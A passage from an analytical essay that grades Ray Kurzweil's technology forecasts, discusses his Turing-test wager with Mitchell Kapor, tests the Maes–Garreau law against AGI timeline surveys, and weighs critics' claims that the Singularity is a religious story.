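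The volunteers' results also depend on how strictly they read the predictions. Another reader required every part of a prediction to be right and gave Kurzweil 10 to 20 percent, whereas Armstrong had given him at least half. He added that the score would rise if he graded sentence by sentence. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that most local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two predictions. One grader marked the one about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true, so Kurzweil got half credit for predicting that most local roads would not change.

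For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong measured how much the graders disagreed. On his scale, a standard deviation of 0 means everyone gave the same grade, and 2 means half said "true" and half said "false". The average was 0.97, about midway between unanimity and an even split. The graders were unanimous on only five predictions, all of which they called false. These described virtual reality so convincing that people could not tell whether a visitor was physically present, and virtual touch that some preferred to the real thing.

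The graders rated one prediction most accurate, that a human underclass would still be an issue. They gave the next highest rating to the prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did, which is much more impressive for 1999. They marked as false the predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, but both seemed to come true a few months later because of the pandemic. Counting these as correct would improve Kurzweil's score but would not strengthen the case for his method, because it did not predict the pandemic.

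Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Good evidence supports the criticism of his self-assessment, but his skill at prediction is harder to judge because nobody has established how well an informed person in 1999 would have done on the same list. Armstrong thought that getting even 30 percent right was much better than chance, but when readers asked him for the chance rate, he said there was no decent way to find one. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies.

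### Three predictions from the original wording

Kurzweil's main prediction about wireless internet came true. He wrote that computers in 2009 would "routinely include wireless technology to plug into the ever-present worldwide network". By his account, virtually all laptops made that year had Wi-Fi, and smartphones could connect through the cellular network. He somewhat overstated the quality of 2009 connections when he promised "reliable, instantly available, very high bandwidth communication". The main prediction was not certain to come true when he made it, because the first Wi-Fi standard dated only from 1997 and hardly any laptops had Wi-Fi built in.

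**Kurzweil was wrong about dictation.** He predicted that "the majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition", with accuracy far better than that of human transcriptionists, although people would still use keyboards. Only the part about keyboards had plainly come true. He graded the prediction partially correct, while conceding that dictation did not account for the majority of text. His main evidence was that a dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009. Kurzweil had built speech-recognition products and knew the technology better than most people, but he seems to have underestimated how many people would rather type, especially in an office where everyone can hear them.

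**The prediction about three-dimensional chips is disputed.** It was that "three-dimensional chips are commonly used, and there is a transition taking place" from single-layer ones. Early in 2010 Kurzweil defended it by saying that many if not most semiconductors were already three-dimensional. In October he made that claim only for image sensors and for tiny mechanical devices made on silicon. IEEE Spectrum called the technology a niche product and cited a market forecast that it would reach about 25 percent of memory chips by 2015, but only about 6 percent of other semiconductors. Kurzweil's review cites a similar 6 percent forecast as if it supported the prediction.

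"Commonly used" was false in 2009, but the claim about a transition was defensible. Manufacturers switched most flash memory to stacked layers during the following decade, and AI processors now use stacked memory too. A verdict of "weakly false for 2009, and right about the direction" seems fair, though someone who gave more weight to the transition could reasonably mark the prediction weakly true.

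### 2029

Kurzweil's most important dated prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, is not yet due. He has made this prediction since 1999, and in 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against him. Their $20,000 wager is the first on Long Bets, a site for public wagers run by the Long Now Foundation. The money will go to the winner's chosen charity.

The rules are much stricter than most descriptions of the Turing test. Three human judges each interview one computer and three people by text, and the people try to show that they are human. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Kapor wins if no machine has passed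 by the end of 2029.

Kapor argued that people learn much of what they know by having bodies and emotions and living among other people. He thought a good judge would eventually detect a machine that had only read about these things. In two hours, a judge has time to ask how a joke went wrong, return to it later, and check whether the answers are consistent.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a shorter version in "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" (2025). Their 284 participants were students and paid online workers. In each five-minute round, a judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 percent of its rounds when it had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, and in 36 percent when it had only basic instructions.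 They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23 percent.

If the judges had been unable to tell the difference, they would have taken the machine for the human half the time. They did so 73 percent of the time, which means they found it more convincing than the real person. In 1950, Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This result is a good test of that forecast, which came true about 25 years late.

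The study does not settle the wager. Each judge divided five minutes between two conversations, so the machine had to imitate a person for only a few short messages. The wager would require it to do so for two hours with each of three judges who could prepare their questions, and its persona may contradict itself in a conversation that long. The study's judges also had to choose one of two candidates, whereas the wager requires a separate verdict on each of four.

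The systems have improved a great deal since then, as METR's time horizons show. These measure performance on work tasks rather than conversation, but a model that can keep track of a long programming task should also be better at keeping track of what it said an hour ago. Kurzweil now looks more likely than not to win, if somebody builds a machine for the test. AI companies usually train their models to identify themselves as AI, but a contestant would have to invent a life story, make plausible mistakes and hide how much it knew. As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet run the full test.

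Kurzweil also predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do anything any human can do, and winning the wager would not prove that. In late 2026, this broader claim is much harder to defend. In the figures Naam cites, OpenAI's models still failed some research tasks that would take a person only minutes. Sounding human for two hours does not require all the skills of a good research assistant, and a system with those skills might fail the test by answering too well.

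In a film Kurzweil made about his ideas, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win the money in that case, but thinks his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because critics say he is wrong by decades or centuries. Four years would be a small error for a forecast made in 1999. But he should say how late would be too late, since otherwise no date could prove him wrong.

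Hardware has fallen behind Kurzweil's forecast. He predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in 2025 at $1,999, with an advertised peak of 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second at very low precision. That is 1.7 × 10^15 per $1,000, about a sixth of the target two years late, even without counting the cost of the rest of the computer. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the shortfall is nearly 200-fold. AI companies made up for this by spending more, so the shortfall matters more to Kurzweil's explanation of why a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029 than to whether one will.

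Some readers of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil's predictions come true consistently late. If they are always ten years late, his 2029 date for a machine passing as human becomes 2039. If events move at half the speed he expects, the thirty years from 1999 become sixty, which moves the date to 2059. Neither adjustment suits language software. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed in 2020 that Kurzweil had been too optimistic about hardware and biology but much better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation. Progress since then fits that pattern, so his poor record on virtual reality is not much of a guide to when a machine will pass as human.

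### Medicine, nanorobots and long life

In medicine Kurzweil's dates look much worse. He predicted that bioengineered treatments would reduce the toll from cancer and heart disease by 2009, and he later graded that prediction as correct. By his figures, the American death rate from heart disease fell 19 percent between 1999 and 2006, and the rate from cancer fell 11 percent between 1999 and 2007. But he attributes much of this to better scans and to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, and he calls only some of these early examples of bioengineering. The death rate from cardiovascular disease had already fallen by a third between 1950 and 2000. He was in effect predicting that an old trend would continue because of bioengineering, which contributed little to it.

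In the same review he wrote that a company he advised had "cured pulmonary hypertension, a fatal disease" by adding a gene to patients' cells, though the treatment was still in human trials. As of 2026, doctors have better drugs for the most severe form of the disease, but only a transplant can cure it. Kurzweil expected computers to turn medicine into an information technology that improved exponentially, and part of it has become one. In January 2020 Moderna finalized the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published, but it then needed most of the year to test and produce the vaccine.

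Even less of his forecast for nanorobots has come true. He predicted that by 2009 engineers would have demonstrated autonomous machines, built atom by atom, with onboard computers. He graded this partially correct because chips had features about 30 nanometers across and researchers could place single atoms, but neither of those is an autonomous machine. He expected full-scale nanoengineering, in which people build large objects with molecular precision, in the middle to late 2020s. Researchers have since folded DNA into tiny carriers that take a clotting drug to tumors in mice, but no hospital uses robots in patients' bloodstreams. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects nanobots to connect brains to computers in the 2030s.

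*The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that human life expectancy would be over a hundred in 2019. In the United States it was 78.8. Kurzweil now expects that around 2030 the most diligent people will reach "longevity escape velocity", when medical progress adds at least a year to their remaining life expectancy every year. American life expectancy at birth was 78.5 in 2009 and 79.0 in 2024, a gain of half a year in fifteen years. The pandemic and drug overdoses held it back, and an average is weak evidence about the most diligent people. But no such change has begun to show among healthy old people, where it probably would have by now.

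### Garreau's law student

Garreau also gave his imagined law student a date. In the *Prologue* to *Radical Evolution*, published in 2005, he moves forward "a decade and a half", to 2020. He offered the scene only as a scenario, so a wrong detail does not discredit him as a forecaster the way it would Kurzweil, but readers can still check the details against what has happened since.

| The Enhanced classmates | 2020 | 2026 |
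| --- | --- | --- |
| Remember everything and read books in minutes | No | No, though software can summarize a book in a minute |
| Have muscular bodies with little exercise | No | No, though new drugs bring large weight loss |
| Message silently and receive information in their heads | No | Only a small number of patients, mostly with paralysis, use brain implants to control computers or produce words |
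| Go without sleep for a week or more | No | No |
| Feel no lasting acute pain after a vaccination | No | No |
| Stop a wound bleeding by concentrating on it | No | No |

None of it had happened by 2020, and only partial versions of three items have appeared in the six years since. The weight-loss drugs are the closest to what Garreau had in mind. He asked what overweight people would do when offered a gadget to monitor and alter their metabolism. By 2024, about one American adult in eight had taken one of the new drugs, according to a poll by the health-research organization KFF. But the drugs do not give anyone a ripped body, and users lose muscle along with fat.

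A law student in 2026 has something like the Enhanced classmates' abilities, but on her laptop. A language model can read a long judgment in seconds, find the relevant passage and draft an argument, and OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023. Garreau expected the important technology to move from the outside world into the body, but in this case external technology provided the abilities first. The social result also differs, because a student can start or stop using the software at any time, and "The Rest" can often afford a version of it. His question about classmates who refuse still applies, because a student who writes every memo unaided may find it hard to keep up.

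### Vinge's range

Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. No machine had shown superhuman intelligence across the board by 2023, and none has since, though computers surpass people at a growing number of specific tasks. On the natural reading, the prediction did not come true on time. Someone could argue that the means existed in 2023 and only needed more money and time, but nobody can test that until such a machine exists.

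Vinge's wider range, from 2005 to 2030, is still open, with about four years left. Its lower limit held, since nothing of the kind happened before 2005. If he had thought every year in the range equally likely, he would have given the event roughly an 85 percent chance of happening by the end of 2026. Its absence counts somewhat against his forecast, but not decisively, because Vinge, who died in March 2024, never said how likely he thought each part of the range was. The last few years of the range looked like the tail of a failed forecast in 2015, but after the progress in AI since 2020 they look like its most likely part.

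## Do forecasters place the Singularity within their own lifetimes?

Vinge was 48 when he made his forecast and could reasonably hope to live through the whole range, since he would have turned 86 in its last year, 2030. He died six years before it ended. Critics have long suspected that people who forecast the Singularity tend to choose dates within their own expected lifetimes, whether or not they notice. They call this tendency the Maes–Garreau law.

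### How the law got its name

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to copy their minds into computers to avoid dying. In 1993 she gave a talk about them in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". The roboticist Rodney Brooks later described the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and had plotted the dates they predicted against the years they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the two matched for each person.

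Nobody can check this, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. The match could also be a coincidence. If most of these people were about fifty and expected uploading in about twenty years, their dates would fall near their seventieth birthdays even if none of them had thought about death.

Garreau noticed the same hope while reporting *Radical Evolution*, and suggested that it affected forecasts of other technologies too. Kevin Kelly, the critic of Kurzweil's milestone chart, combined the two observations into a law and named it after Maes and Garreau. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) defines the Point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, and sets it one year short of that person's life expectancy. His law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point".

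Kelly's law is weaker than the pattern Brooks described. It requires only that the predicted date come before the forecaster's death, whereas the dates in Maes's plot clustered near the end of life. A forecast can easily meet this condition by chance. A 40-year-old who expects to live to 80, for example, meets it with any date in the next 39 years.

Even so, Kelly's own data barely support it. He and a researcher collected all the predictions of the Singularity they could find. About half, not "most", fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even on the generous assumption that everyone lived to 100.

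Kelly's second explanation is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they tend to picture futures they could live to see. This would apply even to forecasters who don't want to live forever. He points out that forecasters in 2007 expected several unrelated events around 2040, including the peak of world population, and he calls 2040 the baby boomers' Maes–Garreau Point. But with a life expectancy of 80, people born between 1946 and 1964 have Points ranging from 2025 to 2043, so many other dates would also have matched.

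### Ninety-five predictions

Stuart Armstrong, who organized the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, tested the law with Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster was likely to die, and they compared that year with the predicted one.

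Of the 55 predictions, 12 (22 percent) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, 17 percent would have fallen that close, so the predictions hardly cluster there. *AI timeline predictions*, a LessWrong post, analyzes a smaller sample, in which the dates range from 41 years before death to more than 50 years after it.

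That is good evidence against the strict law, but the weak one is harder to judge. In the same post, Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and found that fewer than half of the predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime (31 of 65, or 19 of 46 when he counted each person once). However, he included people of unknown age only if their predicted dates were so late that they would obviously be dead by then, which biases the count against the law. He also did not separate people who looked forward to AI from people who feared it, and Kelly's law is only about favorable predictions.

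AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a different test, which checks whether older people predict shorter waits for AI. Under the strict law, a 30-year-old should expect to wait about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten. In a cleaned-up version of the database, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. A few extremely distant dates could obscure a weak relationship, but a strong one should have been visible.

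AI Impacts adds that the law may still hold for uploading or the Singularity. Human-level AI would not obviously save anyone's life, so a forecaster who fears death has less reason to want it soon. This is a fair point, and it means nobody has properly tested Maes's original claim, which was about uploading.

Armstrong and Sotala found better support for a different pattern, in which forecasters always predict AI in about 15 to 25 years. Just over a third of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, which suggests that newer forecasters might be repeating an old mistake. A date twenty years off is convenient because it is close enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. Such a date also fits Kelly's law if the forecaster has more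 than twenty years to live.

The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts predicted the same dates as everyone else, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the column Armstrong and Sotala used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted people by field, he found that 54 percent of researchers working on general AI predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47 percent of futurists, 27 percent of other AI researchers and 13 percent of everyone else. The habit of predicting general AI about twenty years ahead therefore seems strongest among those most committed to the idea.

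### Would a bias make the forecast wrong?

Even if the law did hold for the Singularity, a forecaster who would have named 2045 whatever the evidence would give us no reason to think that date more or less likely. A cancer patient who predicts a cure within five years may be guided by hope, but her hope does not slow the research.

The law also casts more doubt on a bare opinion than on an argument. Kurzweil published his formula, so readers can check it without knowing his age. Bias could still have affected his choices, such as how much computing counts as a Singularity. But under his formula, making that threshold a thousand times higher or lower would move the date by only six or seven years, so this choice alone gave him little room to fit the date to his lifespan.

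Kurzweil, who was born in February 1948, will be 81 for most of 2029, his date for human-level AI, and 97 for most of 2045, his date for the Singularity. Sotala assumes that people die at 80, which would put Kurzweil's death in 2028. His date for human-level AI is one year after that, so it fits the strict law almost exactly, but his date for the Singularity is 17 years after. At recent death rates, about one in twenty American men aged 78, Kurzweil's age in 2026, will live to 97.

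Kurzweil therefore has a good chance of seeing the Singularity in 2045 only if his forecast of longevity escape velocity around 2030 also comes true. Kelly noted that longer lives push the Maes–Garreau Point later. Someone who expects to live indefinitely has no such Point, so any date he predicts satisfies the Maes–Garreau law.

Other writers fit the pattern less neatly. Good, who was in his late forties when he wrote his famous paper, thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000, when he would be 83. But Hanson, in one of his 1998 essays, put the next great change about a century and a half away, well beyond a normal lifespan. Kurzweil does not fit the twenty-year pattern either. He has predicted AI by 2029 since 1999, while someone who always expected it in twenty years would now be predicting 2046.

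### What other forecasters expect now

Most current forecasts are about AGI or something like it, and each group of forecasters has its own definition. The most demanding is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system existed.

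The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, also said 80 percent, with a median of 2047. News reports tend to drop the "if". Multiplying the two expert figures gives only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50 percent in the later 2050s. (This is approximate, since the medians of two questions do not combine exactly.)

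The panel may be too cautious. Its experts expected the best AI system to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

A question in the same survey that is much closer to the Singularity itself uses the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9, and level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans, the comparison Vinge made for the Singularity. On average, experts gave AI an 11 percent chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent.

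AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the median date by which researchers saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18, rather than staying constant. However, only about 10 percent of those invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

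In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. For the first, one system must pass a Turing-style test, do well on language and mathematics tests, and learn an old video game. The second requires a two-hour Turing test, much like the one in Kurzweil's wager with Kapor, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so a machine could win Kurzweil's bet years before it met this definition.

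The shortest timelines for a broad definition come from people who entered a yearly forecasting survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, entrants in the 2025 round had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This is not the organization's own forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the same year but uses a broader definition that seems to include physical work. The entrants' combined forecast for 2025 benchmarks was about right, which counts in their favor, though a good forecast for one year doesn't establish much about the next five.

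| Who | Event | Median date | Kurzweil's age that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 | 80 |
| Kurzweil | AI can do anything any human can | 2029 | 81 |
| Entrants in the 2025 forecasting survey | AI beats humans at every cognitive task | 2030 | 82 |
| Metaculus users | "First general AI system", including robotics | 2032 | 84 |
| AI researchers, asked in 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 94 |
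| Superforecasters | Panel agrees that AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2047 | 99 |
| Panel experts | Same | 2050 | 102 |
| AI researchers, asked in 2024 | Every occupation could be automated | 2098 | 150 |

Kurzweil's 2029 is still early for such a broad claim, but as of 2026 other forecasters give similar dates. None of these groups was asked about the merger of people and machines that he predicts for 2045.

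The forecasters' professions and commitments seem to matter more than their ages. Epoch AI describes the entrants in the 2025 survey as mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds that public statements often put AI about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people do, as one would expect if people with exciting views are keener to publish them. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Anthropic's staff know more about the newest models and also stand to gain if they succeed, so the gap could reflect knowledge, interest or both. They are also probably younger than the average adult, so under the strict law they should expect such advances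 later.

Definitions matter even more. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 percent thought AGI already existed. Even within AI Impacts' survey, the date for automating every occupation was 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply, though machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. A researcher who was 40 when she answered would be 58 at the earlier date and 114 at the later one, so whether she seems to follow the Maes–Garreau law depends on which question she was asked.

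## Is the Singularity a religious story?

Some critics who suspect that forecasters want to escape death go further and call the Singularity a religious hope in technical language. The best-known version of this criticism is a joke in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, where, according to the SF Encyclopedia, a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture, Christ will lift living Christians to heaven and leave everyone else behind.

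Readers disagree about how unkind the joke is. Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow borrowed the phrase for the title of a comic novel. The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of the novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, calls MacLeod's use "clearly dismissive and ironic". A commenter in *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2010), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, thought his use of the phrase was not straightforwardly negative. MacLeod's plot supports the commenter's reading, because the nerds turn out to be right and do become conscious software.

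Richard Dooling, an American novelist and law professor, adapted the phrase for *Rapture for the Geeks* (2008), his book about what might happen if machines became smarter than people. Despite the title, he finds the prospect alarming and compares it with earlier dangers such as nuclear weapons. The same year, IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* introduced a special issue in which the science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision".

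The joke leaves out the important fact that only believers go up in the Rapture. A medical nanobot, if anyone ever builds one, would work just as well in a patient who had never heard of Kurzweil.

### Geraci's comparison

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, developed the comparison in detail. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) identifies three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live in there. Geraci finds the same elements in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) gives page references for these parallels.

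| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Kurzweil's books | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A divided world | Evil powers make good people suffer | Slow, forgetful, mortal bodies hold minds back | Loose |
| An imminent end | God will soon defeat evil | Human-level AI by 2029, the Singularity by 2045 | Close on timing, but without a last judgement |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | Nanobots rebuild the body, and people also use virtual ones | Close |
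| The dead return | God raises them | Software re-creates them | Close in aim |
| A transformed cosmos | A new kingdom free of evil | Intelligence spreads until the universe "wakes up" | Close |

The first row fits worst because Kurzweil's account has no devil and no damned. Geraci says that these authors treat the mind as valuable and the body as a hindrance, but this describes Moravec better than Kurzweil. Moravec wanted minds to leave their bodies, while Kurzweil has mainly predicted since 2005 that people will keep their brains and add machines to them. Kurzweil also discusses how self-copying nanobots could destroy life on Earth, so a good outcome isn't certain in his account, as God's victory is in the Book of Revelation.

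The last row fits best. James Williams, in *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, quotes Kurzweil as saying of a universe full of intelligence, "That's about as close to God as I can imagine." Kurzweil's charts of computing give little support to this part of the story. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so unless intelligence can spread faster than light, it could not fill even our own galaxy until long after 2045.

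Geraci also argues that the belief in uploading and transcendent machines results from the influence of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas on Western culture. Besides the resemblance between these beliefs, his main evidence is Japan, where, in Shinto, objects as well as people can have sacred power. In the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first robots. Geraci sees this as a different way to combine religion and robotics, one that doesn't involve escaping the body.

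Japan alone is a weak test, since it differs from the United States in much more than religion. The wish to outlive the body is also older and more widespread than Christianity. Some Chinese emperors, for example, poisoned themselves with elixirs meant to make them immortal. Kurzweil's upbringing does not settle the question either. His parents were secular Jews from Vienna who sent him to a Unitarian church, where the children studied a different religion every six months. He could have picked up the apocalyptic pattern there or from American culture, or he could have arrived at similar hopes because he disliked the idea of dying.

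Some religious scholars emphasize the differences instead. According to Geraci and Robinson, the theologian Noreen Herzfeld granted that digital technology might offer advantages like those that religions promise, but thought its advocates were at odds with most of what Christians mean by transcendence. Michael DeLashmutt, in *Immanence for Transcendence*, criticizes Kurzweil and Moravec for putting their faith in technology to end human and cosmic finitude. In Christian teaching, people receive eternal life from God, but in Kurzweil's forecast they build it themselves. (Thompson's theological review of Garreau made a related complaint, that Garreau trusted human choices too much.)

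### Bringing back a father

Kurzweil's father, a musician, died in 1970. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn describes a scene from a documentary filmed in 2009 in which Kurzweil stands in a storage unit among boxes of his father's photographs, letters, newspaper clippings and financial documents. "I do plan to bring back my father," he says. He expects an AI to use such records to re-create his father.

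*Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as conceding that "philosophically, that is not your father", but adding that the re-creation would be "more like my father than my father would be, were he to live". This may be less absurd than it sounds, because a living father would have changed with age, and a good imitation of the man in the letters might resemble that man more closely. But it would still be an imitation, whereas resurrection means the return of the person himself.

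The boxes also leave much about Kurzweil's father undetermined. A million typed pages would hold about two billion bytes, roughly 1/230,000 of what it would take to list where every connection in one brain leads. A useful description of a person might be much shorter than a complete wiring list, but many different minds could have written the same letters. Two teams working from the same boxes could produce different versions of him, with no way to tell which was right. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil describes a more modest project, a chatbot that answers questions with sentences his father wrote.

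The philosopher Diane Proudfoot examines the hope of immortality as software in "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", her chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor and colleagues. She uses the term "patternism" for Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern, like a piece of music, and survives wherever the pattern does.

The main problem is that a computer can run the same pattern twice. Suppose engineers scan Anna and start two copies, one in Boston and one in Tokyo. If both copies are Anna, they must be the same person. But they have different experiences and can disagree with each other, so they are two people. At least one is therefore not Anna, and neither has a better claim than the other. Making only one copy does not help, since that copy has no better claim to be Anna than either of the two would have had.

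A patternist can reply that being the same person is not what matters, as the philosopher Derek Parfit argued about similar cases. If someone with Anna's memories and character carries on, that may be about as good as ordinary survival. But a patternist who says this gives up the claim that Anna herself lives forever. Kurzweil acknowledged the problem in 2005, admitting that if someone copied him in his sleep and then offered to dispose of the original, he would refuse. He prefers to replace the brain gradually, though he also noticed that this produces the same machine as copying.

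Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist who replied to Proudfoot in the same collection, agreed that the vision closely parallels religion and thought religion had directly inspired it. But he dismissed her distinctions about identity as "analytic nitpicking" with no practical consequences. They do seem to have practical consequences for anyone deciding whether to enter a scanner that destroys the brain.

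Proudfoot also suggests a psychological explanation, terror management theory, which holds that people cling to beliefs promising survival because they fear death. The evidence for the theory has weakened since 2012. In Many Labs 4, a replication project with more than 2,000 participants, reminders of death did not have the effect that a classic experiment had reported. Proudfoot says that explaining the belief this way does not show it to be false.

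### A reader who had lost her faith

O'Gieblyn (2017) writes in *God in the Machine* that she first read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2006, a few years after she dropped out of Bible school and stopped believing in God. In the WNYC Studios interview *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology*, she says she became obsessed with transhumanism, which offered the possibility of living forever and even of resurrecting the dead.

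O'Gieblyn's Bible school had taught her that history was divided into stages leading up to Christ's return, and that she was living in the second-to-last. Kurzweil also divided history into six epochs and placed his readers in the fourth, a few decades before people would merge with their machines. For O'Gieblyn, his book brought back a story she had lost, with evolution in place of God.

Her essay explains the appeal of these books better than a list of parallel passages can. But it describes only one reader's experience, and her training made her unusually likely to notice the similarities. A reader without that training might have bought the same book to learn about computers. Kurzweil's own online library reproduces her essay, so he or his staff evidently did not mind readers seeing the comparison.

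### What a resemblance can show

Kurzweil had answered the charge in *The Singularity Is Near*. The writer George Gilder had described his ideas as offering a substitute to people who had lost their religious faith. Kurzweil granted that there were similarities, but said he had reached his views by trying to time his inventions, not by looking for a new faith. Being a Singularitarian, he wrote, is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". He criticized religions in turn, arguing that they have taught people to accept death because nobody could prevent it. He used the term "deathist meme" for the belief that death gives life meaning.

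Kurzweil's defense is convincing for his claims about the price of computing, which anyone can check. It is less convincing for his claims that the universe will awaken and that a copy of a person is that person. In the same chapter he also says that people need a new religion, so he has little reason to object when scholars of religion study his ideas.

In another chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello call belief in the Singularity "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith because the arguments for it are not good enough. They do not conclude that the Singularity won't happen, since a poorly supported belief can still be true.

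A prediction's resemblance to a religious story proves little about whether it will come true. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities, and the survivors build a peaceful world government. The plot follows the pattern of a religious apocalypse, including the new kingdom at the end. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next year. Atomic bombs were first used in 1945, but no world government followed. Similarly, machines could surpass people at every task without making anyone immortal.

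Prophecies of a transformed world have nearly always failed, which is a fair reason to be cautious at first about another one. Geraci remarks in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books have a poor record of bringing about apocalyptic outcomes. But most failed prophecies rested on scripture or revelation, while Kurzweil's rests partly on measurements, and his record on dated predictions is mixed. Once there is direct evidence about what AI systems can do, the failure of older prophecies should count for much less.

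The religious comparison is more useful for explaining behavior:

- **Style.** Epochs, an inevitable destiny and a universe that wakes up have familiar precedents in scripture, and they do little work in the argument about computers.
- **Community.** Singularity University received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places in its first graduate program. In Geraci's survey, 30 percent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic, although the people who answered had chosen to take part.
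- **Dates.** People who hope to be saved want it to happen in time, which is the idea behind the Maes–Garreau law, though forecasts of human-level AI do not clearly follow it.

Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) goes further, arguing that asking whether the Singularity is true misunderstands prophecy, which reveals what its authors think about human beings. That may be a rewarding way to read Kurzweil, but he also made dated predictions and bet $10,000 on one of them, so they can also be judged on whether they come true.

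### Gebru and Torres's political criticism

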